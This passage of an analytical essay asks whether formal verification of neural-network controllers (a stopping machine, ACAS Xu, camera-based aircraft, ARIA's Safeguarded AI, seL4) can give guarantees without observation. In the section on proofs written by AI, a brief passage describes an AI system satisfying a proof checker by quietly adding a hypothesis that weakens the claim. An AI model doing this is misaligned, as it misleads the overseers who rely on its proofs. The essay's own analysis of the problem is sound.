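The figure of 1.25 follows from their model of the car. In that model, the car's next position equals c + 2x − y, plus the shift in the wind, plus the previous sensor error, minus twice the current one. It is therefore less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 3 metres from the centre, which is half the width of the road. (Whether a real car and a real wind follow the model is a matter for the surroundings premise.)

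The network, however, receives (x + 4)/8 instead of x. The limit of −3.25 metres therefore reaches the verifier as 0.09375, a number that means nothing to an expert on cars. Daggitt and colleagues built Vehicle so that engineers can write the property once, in metres. The tool translates it into one version for training the network, one for the verifier and one for Agda, a proof assistant in which they proved that the car stays on the road. Without such a tool, people write the property three times and judge informally whether the versions agree. Daggitt and colleagues have proved the translations for training and for the verifier correct, but not the one into Agda.

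A mismatch here could be dangerous. Suppose a software update changes the scaling in the car to (x + 5)/10, while the network and its proof stay the same. The theorem is still true of the numbers the network receives. But with the new scaling, it guarantees that c is within 1.25 of −0.8(2x − y) instead of −(2x − y), so the bound is centered on only four-fifths of the correction the car needs.

Some input values that a verifier checks have no meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input coded as 0 or 1. Treating the two values separately slows the verifier down, so people usually let the input take any value from 0 to 1. The verifier may then reject a good network because of what it does when the input is 0.97, which means neither yes nor no. Widening the range this way can't make a false guarantee look true, but someone has to know what the input stands for to see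 that the counterexample is harmless.

Engineers who know how the software scales its inputs can work out a priori how many metres each number represents. Daggitt and colleagues say that their method does not easily apply to images or language, which lack clear criteria of correctness. A pixel's brightness can be measured, but no rescaling of brightness values identifies the people and vehicles that traffic rules are about.

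### A pedestrian behind a van

Seshia, Desai and colleagues argue in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that it is very hard, and perhaps impossible, to write a formal specification for a task in which a network imitates human perception. The whole system is often easier to specify. For an emergency braking system, they require the vehicle to stay more than some minimum distance from any obstacle whenever it is moving. This requirement is precise and doesn't mention pixels, but it doesn't determine how the network should label a particular image. Seshia and colleagues had used such requirements to work out which images to search for failures, but this gave them no specification for the network itself.

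Another proposal defines robustness in terms of scenes. Let s₁ and s₂ be descriptions of what is in front of the camera, such as the positions of vehicles and people, and let R(s₁) and R(s₂) be the images those scenes produce. A network f is semantically robust if it gives similar answers for similar scenes, so that f(R(s₁)) is close to f(R(s₂)) whenever s₁ is close to s₂. This is closer to what a buyer wants than robustness to small pixel changes. To use this definition, someone has to describe R, which depends on light, lenses and weather.

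The same notation can express a difficulty that, like that of the wall and the low moon, no improvement in networks would remove. In s₁, a pedestrian stands hidden behind a van parked at the kerb. s₂ is the same scene without the pedestrian. Both scenes produce the same image x. The network has to say whether there is a pedestrian in the street. The correct answer differs between the scenes, but f(x) is the same for both, so every function of the image is wrong in at least one scene.

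One could call the specification unfair and require the network to report only pedestrians the camera can see. "No" would then be correct in both scenes, but the car, relying on that answer, might still drive past the van at full speed just as the pedestrian steps out. One could also give the network a second camera or an image from a few seconds earlier, which might show the pedestrian walking behind the van. The network could then distinguish these two scenes, but not a similar pair in which the pedestrian was already hidden when the car turned into the street.

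A more promising reply is to specify what the car should do instead of what the network should recognise. Slowing down beside a parked van is reasonable whether or not someone is behind it, so a network given only the image can still output a correct command when the image is ambiguous. But to choose this command, the engineer has to know that people step out from behind vans, which she cannot learn from the weights or from x. She also has to know what other scenes produce x, because in one of them a lorry may be following too closely, and slowing down may cause a collision.

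A buyer might instead accept some errors, but the lowest achievable error rate depends on how often vans hide pedestrians, which is an empirical fact about streets. If a pedestrian is hidden behind 2% of the vans in images like x, a network that always answers "no" is wrong 2% of the time, and no other network that uses the image alone can do better.

### Whether a specification can be wrong

All of this assumes that a specification can be mistaken, but on one respectable view it cannot. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, starts with the definition of the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The definition alone is only mathematics. It becomes a specification when someone gives it "normative governance" over a program by deciding that the program must conform to it. Any mismatch then counts against the program, as with the function s and the chip. If the program returns 4 for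 12 and 18, it is wrong, because the answer is 6.

On this account a specification sets the standard of correctness, so it cannot fall short of that standard. A manufacturer could decide that the stopping machine is correct if it stops on every reading in the box. "Stop" would then be the correct command there by definition, and anyone who had followed the interval proof would know a priori that the function s conforms. (Whether the physical device conforms is, Turner adds, an empirical matter.)

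For some tasks, the specification is a matter of definition. If a client wants a network that sorts numbers into ascending order, experience can't refute the definition of ascending order. Knowing that the verified property is the one that matters then requires very little beyond knowing what the client wants.

A program can meet its specification and still not do what people need. Engineers call the check for this problem "validation", as distinct from "verification". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of customers who want a phone app that filters out annoying calls. A developer might specify that the app blocks every number on a list of call centres and updates the list every few days. If a call centre gets a new number the day after an update, its calls will get through even though the app meets its specification. Developers try to prevent this with surveys, prototypes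 and focus groups, which all involve observing what people want.

Turner's account allows for this. He describes gathering requirements as building a theory of what clients want. Developers test and revise the theory until it is stable, then adopt it as the standard for the program. In a phrase he takes from Wittgenstein, the empirical proposition has been "hardened into a rule". According to the encyclopedia, he also allows people to revise a specification that turns out to misstate what clients and users intended. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, since the same sentence can be both the standard for a program and a hypothesis about what its users need.

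But adopting a hypothesis as a rule adds no evidence for it. Someone who defined correct digit recognition as "the same label everywhere within 0.4" would have to say that the certified network read the handmade images correctly and that the people misread them. Any bank that used such a network to read cheques would reject this conclusion and change the definition.

The defender of norms can still point out that the engineer can know her own purposes without observing anything. She can simply decide that the machine should prevent collisions without causing worse ones, and such a decision isn't a hypothesis. But according to the specification premise, stopping serves this purpose whenever the reading lies in the box. That is false on the railway crossing, although her purpose hasn't changed. Barwise blamed unanticipated situations of this kind for many bugs. Someone has to take measurements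 at a crossing to find out whether a gate there produces a reading near (1.0, 0.5).

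## Guarantees that include sensors, machines and surroundings

The remaining premise is about the surroundings and rules out cases such as oil on the floor. Engineers can turn part of it into mathematics by writing equations for the brakes, the floor and the sensor, then proving properties of the equations and the network together. These proofs have revealed failures that theorems about networks alone did not reveal, but somebody still has to measure some of the numbers in the equations, such as the friction of the floor.

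### Following a set of states through time

Open-loop verification proves a property of a single run of the network, as the interval proof did for the stopping machine. Closed-loop verification also covers repeated runs, in which each command changes the machine's state and the new state changes the next reading. The usual method is reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the system can reach and checks whether any of them is unsafe.

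For the stopping machine this requires a model of its motion and its sensor. Suppose it drives at 10 metres per second and takes a reading every 0.2 seconds, so it moves 2 metres between readings. An obstacle d metres ahead returns an echo of 1.4 − 0.1d, which is 1.0 at 4 metres, and the clutter can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The score is then 2.8 − 0.2d minus the clutter. Once the machine starts to brake, it keeps braking until it stands still, which takes

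v²/(2μg)

metres. Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81), and μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the floor. On a dry floor with μ = 0.85 the braking distance is 6 metres. A state is unsafe if d is 0 or less.

1. Choose a starting set. Here the machine is driving, and the obstacle is 13 to 14 metres away.
2. Bound the network's output on that set. The score is at most 2.8 − 2.6 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the machine drives on.
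3. Calculate the next set, which is 11 to 12 metres.
4. Check it against the unsafe states. It contains none, so repeat from the second step.
5. At 11 to 12 metres the score can be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3, so the analysis has to follow both commands. If the machine brakes, it comes to rest 5 to 6 metres from the obstacle. If it drives on, the next set is 9 to 10 metres.
6. At 9 to 10 metres the score is at least 0.1. The machine brakes and comes to rest 3 to 4 metres from the obstacle. No states are left to follow.

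In this model, then, the machine always stops at least 3 metres short. If oil on the floor lowers μ to 0.5, the network and its scores stay the same, but the braking distance becomes 10.2 metres, and a machine that starts to brake 9 to 10 metres from the obstacle always hits it.

A shorter proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true at every step. Here, it is that the obstacle is at least 8.5 metres away whenever the machine takes a reading while driving. The machine drives on only if the score is 0 or less, which requires a distance of at least 10.5 metres, so the next reading comes at 8.5 metres or more. The machine can stop within 8.5 metres on any floor where μ is above 0.6, so the proof covers all such floors and every starting distance of at least 8.5 metres. Once some searching has found the number 8.5, checking it takes two lines.

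For larger networks the verifier's bounds are often loose, so the calculated sets are bigger than the true ones. A proof of safety still holds, but a reported violation may not be real.

### What the ACAS Xu theorems covered

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, designed for unmanned aircraft, show how much the two kinds of verification can differ. The designers first stored the system's advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, then trained 45 networks to replace it, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It scores five options, which are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning do nothing, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

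Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a verifier of that name and checked ten properties of these networks. Six held on every network they tried, including the property that the network advises a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. A seventh held on 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. It reached no answer on an eighth. Another failed on 35 of 36 networks, though people later judged this behaviour acceptable. For the last, the verifier found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. They also tested local robustness at five inputs of one network. At three inputs it was robust to changes of 0.1, and at the other two only to changes of 0.025. (They added that their floating-point arithmetic did not guarantee soundness.)

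Another proven property is the designers' rule that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Formally, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and the two aircraft are flying almost directly at each other, each at 960 feet per second or more. They close at over 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. In that time the strongest turn, 3 degrees per second, moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. The theorem is true, but good advice would come too late to help. Even with the largest initial offset that the property allows, two aircraft at the same height would pass within 200 feet of each other whatever the network advised, and anything under 500 feet usually counts as a near mid-air collision.

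This is not a fault in the work of Katz and colleagues, who left it to future research to show that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted that proof under favourable assumptions. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship, the aircraft under the system's control, also keeps a constant speed. It receives new advice once a second and follows it immediately. It turns at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, and its sensors make no errors.

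They ran the reachability analysis backwards, from collisions to their causes.

1. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice.
2. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft would have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid and ran the networks at each grid point to see whether they would have given the advice that leads to the collision. They discarded the states where the networks would have advised something else.
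4. They repeated this from the remaining states. If a chain of states reaches back beyond 60,760 feet, the distance at which the system switches on, then a collision can follow from an ordinary start. If every chain dies out first, the system is safe.

This analysis covers a system that rounds its inputs to the grid, so Bak and Tran replayed the collisions they found on the original networks. The method usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred with those networks. In one case, the intruder is behind the ownship, which is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the networks command a turn back into it. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but far apart as network inputs.

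Some of these cases would have been hard to find by testing. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters between aircraft that stayed at the same height, they found about 17 collisions in each batch of 1.5 million encounters. When the aircraft began at different heights, they found about one collision in every 21 million. None of the simulations produced a collision with the ownship flying faster than 453 feet per second, but the backward analysis found one at 964 feet per second.

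They also proved safety, but only for the rounded system with an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The networks were an early prototype, so the collisions may not occur in later versions.

The favourable assumptions weaken the proof much more than they weaken the evidence from the collisions. Some real intruders fly straight at constant speed, so a collision that happens even with perfect sensors is a good reason to distrust the networks. But a proof that assumes perfect sensors does not guarantee that an aircraft with ordinary sensors is safe.

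Even with a better network, any proof of collision avoidance would have to assume some limits on how the intruder flies. Bak and Tran note that the system can clearly be unsafe if the intruder is faster than the ownship and manoeuvres to hit it. Nobody can learn how other pilots fly from the network's weights.

### Cameras

For ACAS Xu, geometric formulas connect the positions of the aircraft with the numbers the networks receive. No such formulas exist for a network that steers by camera. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that no established method exists for modelling the range of real images a system might encounter. Researchers have tried three substitutes, each of which needs measurements at a different point.

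One approach is to replace the camera with a generative model that turns the aircraft's position, and a few extra numbers for variations in appearance, into an image. Joined to the controller, it forms a single network that takes a position and returns a command, so the techniques used for ACAS Xu apply again. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) used this method to prove that a controller keeps an aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting positions. The guarantee covers the images the generator can produce. The researchers trained the generator on example images and used a measure called recall to judge how well it covers them. Recall can show that the generator misses some of the collected images, but not that the collection itself lacks certain conditions, such as snow.

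The formula 1.4 − 0.1d is a very simple model of this kind. Suppose a person in a padded coat returns only half the usual echo. The machine might then not start to brake until it is 5 metres away, but it needs 6 metres to stop even on a dry floor. The earlier proof contains no error, but the echo measurements behind the formula did not include a padded coat.

The second approach uses a perception contract instead of a model of the images. The contract states how accurate the sensor and the network that interprets it must be for the rest of the system to be safe. For the stopping machine on a dry floor, the contract could be that every reading taken within 8 metres of an obstacle scores above 0. The machine moves 2 metres between readings, so it will start to brake more than 6 metres away. This half of the argument is a priori once the model of the brakes is given. The other half is to show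 that the sensor fulfils the contract. With the usual echo it does, since every reading within 10.5 metres scores above 0, but with the padded coat only readings within 7 metres are sure to. In the crosswind example of Daggitt and colleagues, the assumption that the position sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres has the same role. Engineers can use a contract to decide what to measure, but they still need the measurements to show that the sensor fulfils it.

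The third approach is to count perception mistakes and include them in the analysis. Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied a network that estimates from images where an aircraft is on a taxiway. They ran it on 11,108 test images and recorded how often it mistook each true position for each other one in a table called a confusion matrix. Dividing each count by the total for its true position gives the estimated probability of each mistake. These probabilities, together with a model of the aircraft's motion, form a Markov chain, in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present one. A program can then calculate exactly the chain's probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, but the mistake probabilities used in the calculation are estimates from the test images. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative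 System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) had earlier used confusion matrices in a similar way for systems that classify objects.

Averaging the mistakes over all conditions can make a collision seem much less likely than it is. Suppose the stopping machine misses 1% of obstacles in dry weather and 20% in rain, that it rains a tenth of the time, and that a collision requires three misses in a row. A single matrix gives an average miss rate of 2.9%, so the probability of three misses is 0.029³, or about 1 in 41,000. But the weather rarely changes between readings. Calculating separately for each kind of weather gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.2³, or about 1 in 1,250.

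*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table of probabilities for each environmental condition. This requires test images from every condition and knowledge of how often each one occurs. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats the environment as an unknown probability distribution. Its method builds a model of perception from sample runs, proves a bound on the probability that the system meets its specification, and then uses observations to validate that bound against the setting where the system will operate.

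Researchers have also considered models that a machine learns for itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that people can analyse formally, and should correct these models as they interact with their environment. It cites earlier work in which such a model's error can be measured. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a system using such a model is safe. Errors can also enter through observations, planning or the execution of plans, and they can persist when the model updates itself.

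### Proof relative to a world model

A larger dispute is whether this kind of proof could make powerful AI systems safe. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such systems should be built only in forms that provably meet stated requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. The world model describes how the system's environment behaves, the safety specification is the property people want, and the verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification.

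Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such models are out of reach because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly thinks that one kind of proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since people do not yet know what much of human RNA does.

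Proponents can answer that a model need not be exact if it errs on the safe side. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for conservative overapproximation where feasible, meaning a model that allows at least everything that can really happen. They add that the model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting. The proof for the stopping machine, for example, assumes only that the floor's friction μ is above 0.6 and that the clutter lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

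This answers the objection about exactness well, but it is less effective against incompleteness, because engineers can only bound the quantities they have thought of. The model of the stopping machine has no term for the slope of the floor. With μ = 0.6 on a floor that falls by one metre in ten, the braking distance is about 10.2 metres instead of 8.5, and the machine can hit the obstacle even though every stated bound holds.

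The usual reply is to choose or build a simpler setting. For example, a warehouse owner can level the floor, keep people out and forbid padded coats. A reply to Dickson's post, apparently by Omohundro, makes this argument and recommends designing systems so that people can verify their safety. Proponents seem to be right that a usable model is possible for warehouses, and perhaps for many other machines. Hatfield-Dodds seems to be right about human biology, which people did not design and cannot simplify. Either way, the guarantee is not a priori, because someone has to inspect the warehouse to learn that its floor is level, and inspect it again when conditions may have changed, such as after a delivery of oil.

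### Physical laws as premises

Proponents also appeal to physical law, which, unlike a list of bounds, covers causes nobody has thought of. For example, no signal travels faster than light, so if an attacker 3 kilometres away responds to something the machine does, the response cannot reach the machine in less than 20 microseconds. An engineer can rely on this limit without knowing anything about the attacker's equipment.

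Physical laws are nevertheless empirical premises. The formula v²/(2μg) follows mathematically from Newton's second law and the rule that friction is proportional to the force pressing two surfaces together. But people accept the second law because of centuries of observation, and the friction rule is only roughly true of rubber tyres. Newton's laws are also inaccurate near the speed of light. The error for a machine moving at 10 metres per second is far too small to matter, but physicists know its size from theories they tested by experiment.

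Kant, however, held that some basic principles of mechanics, including the equality of action and reaction, can be known a priori. Even if he was right, the guarantee would still need values for μ and g. The value of g varies by about half a percent over the Earth's surface, and μ changes when there is oil on the floor. An engineer could use an a priori mechanics to calculate how far the machine slides for each value of μ, but not to find the value for the actual floor.

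### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, is probably the largest public test of these ideas. Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. Many of those settings were physical, such as energy grids and supply chains.

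The programme has since moved towards software. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so it was no longer worth paying a special team to develop the AI the programme needed. Ammann reports in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went instead to tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency also dropped a planned second call for projects that control physical systems, although existing ones will run to completion. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

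ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, the urgency of defending computers against attack, and the lower chance of international agreement on deploying AI only behind verified safeguards. The change is therefore not a concession to Dickson. Even so, the programme will provide less evidence than planned about whether people can build good enough models of physical surroundings.

One of its earlier projects shows where such models come from. A team modelling pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry as part of that work. Ammann accordingly describes the guarantees for planning tools as holding "relative to a formal model". The thesis also cites the American HACMS programme, which had verified software, including the seL4 kernel, but still had test teams attack it on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The software withstood these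 sustained attacks.

### Proofs written by AI systems

The revised programme depends on AI systems writing most of the proofs. The effort needed to prove software correct has historically risen steeply with the software's size, and Ammann expects AI to change this. Ammann cites, among other work, a 2025 *Nature* article by Thomas Hubert and colleagues on AI that does formal mathematics at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

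A small checker can confirm these proofs, just as it can confirm a verifier's proofs. Ammann is especially hopeful about certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. The 8.5 metres in the stopping machine's invariant is a very small example. In the interview, Dalrymple says that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

An AI system can still satisfy the checker by proving something weaker than people wanted. Asked to prove that the stopping machine never hits an obstacle, it might add the hypothesis that μ is above 0.6. The proof would be valid and the checker would accept it, but someone would have to examine the floor to find out whether μ is above 0.6. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then audit. The thesis also points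 out that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

However, cheap proofs would save money and could also make real guarantees considerably better. An engineer who can afford only one proof may have to assume one value of μ, one echo formula and a level floor. If proofs cost almost nothing, she can request thousands and learn that the machine is safe on any level floor with μ above 0.6, or how much slower it must move on a slope. Each such result replaces a premise with a weaker one, which is easier to support and more likely to be true. AI systems can also search for assumptions that people have overlooked, which might have included the level floor here.

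It would not make them a priori. Like the engineer at head office, even a very capable system can prove what happens on every possible floor, but it needs a camera or a maintenance log to find out which floor the second machine is on.

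## Attempts to keep the guarantee a priori

An engineer cannot know any of the four linking premises without observation, as the examples of the oil, the padded coat and the flipped bit show. Someone who accepts this might still try to keep the guarantee a priori by writing the premises into it as conditions, defining the device so that the premises hold automatically, claiming a right to assume them, or having the machine check them while it runs.

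### Making the guarantee conditional

The simplest option is for the manufacturer of the stopping machine to guarantee only that the machine will behave correctly if the linking premises hold. Anyone can know this conditional claim a priori.

Software verifiers already publish guarantees of roughly this form. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs about the seL4 kernel, including that about 340 lines of assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) are correct, that a further 1,200 lines have started the kernel properly, that no other device overwrites its memory, and that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts. The project regards the list as an advantage because someone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code.

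The list of assumptions has also become shorter. An earlier account of the project, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processors, this assumption is no longer needed because an automatic tool now proves that the compiler's output matches the source code. According to *seL4*, proofs could in theory eliminate the remaining assumptions about software too. But some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and have to be "validated by other means". If a cosmic ray changes the memory, for example, the proof's predictions no longer apply.

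The project acknowledges that one assumption on the list is false. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape, but the model omits timing, and an attacker may be able to learn something from how long an operation takes. The proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. People can therefore prove and publish a conditional guarantee while knowing that its condition does not hold.

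The stopping machine's conditional guarantee is also true in both cities, and would be true of a machine with no battery. The buyer learns nothing about her own machine until somebody shows that it meets the condition.

The manufacturer could reply that most guarantees work this way. The plate in a lift states a maximum load, and the passengers have to check that they don't exceed it. With a conditional guarantee, the buyer knows what to inspect and can combine the results. Suppose her inspections put the chance that each premise is false at 0.1%, 2%, 1% and 1%. The chance that at least one is false is then at most the sum, 4.1%, however the premises depend on one another, so she can be at least 95.9% confident that the machine will behave correctly. This is a good reason to pay for the proof. But the four percentages come from inspections, and without them the theorem about adding probabilities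 allows any total up to 100%.

Standards for neural networks similarly tie claims to operating conditions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) calls robustness "inseparable from the domain where a neural network is operating". The domain is the set of possible inputs, which developers describe by attributes of the environment. For a network that detects faces, they might specify that each face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels and is more than 70% visible. A developer who claims that a network's output is stable has to state the domain where the claim applies.

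A deployed network can receive inputs outside its stated domain. Travellers at an airport gate, for example, may wear scarves or masks that leave less than 70% of their faces visible. ISO/IEC therefore also asks for training data that represent the data expected in use, and its guidance covers monitoring and changes in robustness after deployment.

Aviation regulators do something similar. The latest final version of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* appears to be Issue 02, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03, which adds advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the agency's approach depends on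 developers defining how people will use the system, the conditions in which the whole system will operate, and the conditions in which its machine-learning part will operate. The paper proposes a framework for writing these definitions because developers get no further guidance on them. Writing them for an airport requires knowledge of its weather, traffic and birds.

### Defining the device so that it cannot fail

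The manufacturer might instead try to make the premises true by definition. It could define "the deployed network" as whatever device computes s and receives only readings in the box around (1.0, 0.5). It would then be a priori that the deployed network commands a stop. Kripke's metre bar is a respectable precedent for this kind of definition.

Kripke's speaker knows without measuring that the bar was one metre long, although it might have had another length. Speaks (2018), in *The contingent a priori*, explains that the argument relies on two ideas about language. One is that a speaker can use a description, such as "the length of this bar", to fix what a term refers to without making the description its meaning. The other is that some terms are rigid, meaning they refer to the same thing in every possible situation we describe. "One metre" therefore refers to the length the bar actually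 had, even when we discuss what would have happened if someone had heated it.

The manufacturer could copy this by using "Bess" to name the device that, in the second city on Tuesday, receives only readings in the box and computes s for each of them. A bit might have flipped in that device, so it is contingent that Bess computes s. But provided that Bess exists, the manufacturer knows that it computes s without inspecting anything. If Kripke is right, this seems to be an a priori guarantee about a physical object.

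Keith Donnellan objected to Kripke that knowing that a sentence is true differs from knowing the truth it expresses. Suppose we name the first child who will be born in the 22nd century "Newman 1". We then know that the sentence "Newman 1 will be born in the 22nd century" is true, provided any child is born then. But we know nothing about that child, and if we lived to meet her, we could hardly tell her we had known all along that she would be born then. Likewise, the manufacturer knows that the sentence "Bess computes s" is true, but it has learned nothing about any machine.

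Gareth Evans drew a different distinction, using the name "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. "If anyone invented the zip, Julius did" is superficially contingent, since someone other than Julius might have invented it. But anyone who understands the name can see that the sentence is true, whatever the world is like. Evans called a statement deeply contingent if understanding it leaves open whether the world makes it true, and he thought nobody could know such a statement a priori. John Hawthorne later wrote a paper on whether deeply contingent a priori knowledge is possible. Ruffino, in *Superficially and Deeply Contingent A Priori Truths*, counts all three among the critics who doubt that Kripke's examples are genuinely contingent, while other critics doubt that they are genuinely a priori.

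Evans's distinction between superficial and deep contingency fits the stopping machine well. "If Bess exists, Bess computes s" is only superficially contingent, whereas "The machine in front of me will stop" is deeply contingent, because someone can understand it fully without knowing whether it is true. The person in the street needs to know the deeply contingent claim.

Suppose a bit flips in the second city's machine at noon on Tuesday. Then that machine was not Bess, and perhaps nothing was, but the flip does not refute the claim that Bess computes s. To find out whether the machine in front of her is Bess, the buyer still has to inspect the chip and the sensor. If the manufacturer ships 10,000 machines and four have faulty processors, it can truthfully advertise that none of its "deployed networks" has ever failed, since its definition excludes the faulty four. No buyer could tell from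 the definition whether she had bought one of the four. The definition also departs from the ordinary meaning of "deployed network", which includes a network that has crashed.

A description connects "Bess" to the theorem but does not guarantee that the name refers to this box, so the manufacturer could instead try pointing to the box and naming it "Bess". That is closer to what Kripke's speaker does, because he has the bar in front of him. The philosopher Nathan Salmon reports that in lectures in 1986 Kripke conceded that the metre was not a "pure case" of fixing a reference by description, since the description only guides someone who is acquainted with the bar's length. But pointing to a box does not establish that it computes s. The manufacturer could define "computing s" as doing whatever this box does, but then the theorem would no longer apply, because it is about 2 ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2).

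This reply to the manufacturer is compatible with some truths being both contingent and a priori. Another paper called *The contingent a priori* argues that Kripke's examples fail as he gave them, but that a modified version of the metre case succeeds. Even if it does, the speaker who knows a priori that the bar is one metre long still has to hold it against her front door to find out whether it will fit through.

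### Trusting without evidence

Perhaps the engineer doesn't need evidence for the linking premises. Crispin Wright argued in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004) that people may rationally trust some things for which they have none. Every inquiry presupposes something. Someone who reads a thermometer presupposes that her eyes work, and if she has her eyes tested, she presupposes that she can remember the results. If she needed evidence for every presupposition first, she could never begin. Roughly, Wright holds that she is entitled to trust a presupposition of her inquiry on three conditions:

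- if she doubted it, she would have to doubt that the inquiry was worth anything;
- she has no sufficient reason to think it false;
- any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure.

An entitlement of this kind does not depend on having evidence. In this respect it is like Burge's right to believe what other people say, which he once thought could preserve a priori knowledge. If we had such an entitlement to all four linking premises, the guarantee would arguably be a priori. So it matters whether "the sensor works" meets Wright's conditions for entitlement.

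It meets the first, since anyone who doubts the sensor should doubt every reading it gives. It has trouble with the second, because street sensors do get dirty. Suppose 5% of them are dirty on any given morning, independently of one another. An engineer who trusts all 100 of her machines by default is trusting that all 100 sensors are clean, and the chance of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

The third condition is the most important here, and the sensor fails it. In a minute, a technician can put a test plate 4 metres in front of the machine and check whether the echo is 1.0, as it should be. The test relies on the technician's eyes and a tape measure, which are more secure than a sensor that has been outside by a road all winter.

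A defender of the entitlement could answer that this only moves the problem to the tape measure, which the technician hasn't tested. If he had tested it, he would have relied on something else. Wright himself emphasises that anyone who gains evidence takes for granted something about her own powers and circumstances. The defender could then say that people have to stop somewhere and may as well stop at the sensor. But the regress shows only that they must trust something without evidence, not that they may trust whatever they choose. It seems reasonable to stop where there is nothing more reliable to check against. Eyesight and memory in general may meet that condition, but a sensor doesn't, because someone can test it with a metal plate.

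Some sensors are harder to check. Suppose a probe is about to land on a distant moon with a single sensor that nobody can wipe. The team may be right to proceed on the assumption that it works, but they also have evidence from tests before the launch. If the test records show that 5% of such sensors fail on the journey, the team should expect a 5% chance of failure, even if they are entitled to proceed.

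More generally, entitlement cannot provide the guarantee because the presuppositions that best fit Wright's account are too broad. Examples are that our senses are not systematically deceiving us and that the world did not begin five minutes ago. These are true in both cities, so the engineer at head office cannot use them to work out which machine has the dirty sensor.

### Checking the premises while the machine runs

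A more practical proposal, from engineers, is to have the machine make the observations. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer 2016) derives the machine's checks from the safety proof itself. Its example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller sets the flow f in litres per second, negative for draining, and may wait up to ε seconds before setting it again. If the tank holds x litres and has a capacity of m litres, the model allows any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε.

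After t seconds the tank holds x + ft litres. If f is negative or zero, the level has not risen. If f is positive, then because t is at most ε, the level is at most x + (m − x) = m. The same reasoning applies at every later decision, so the tank in the model never overflows.

A real tank may have a leaking valve, and its controller may be a neural network that nobody has verified. So the method derives a condition, called a monitor, that compares each set of measurements with the previous one. Let x⁺ be the new level, f⁺ the flow the controller chose, and t⁺ the time that has passed. The measurements fit the model if

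−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, and neither x nor x⁺ is negative.

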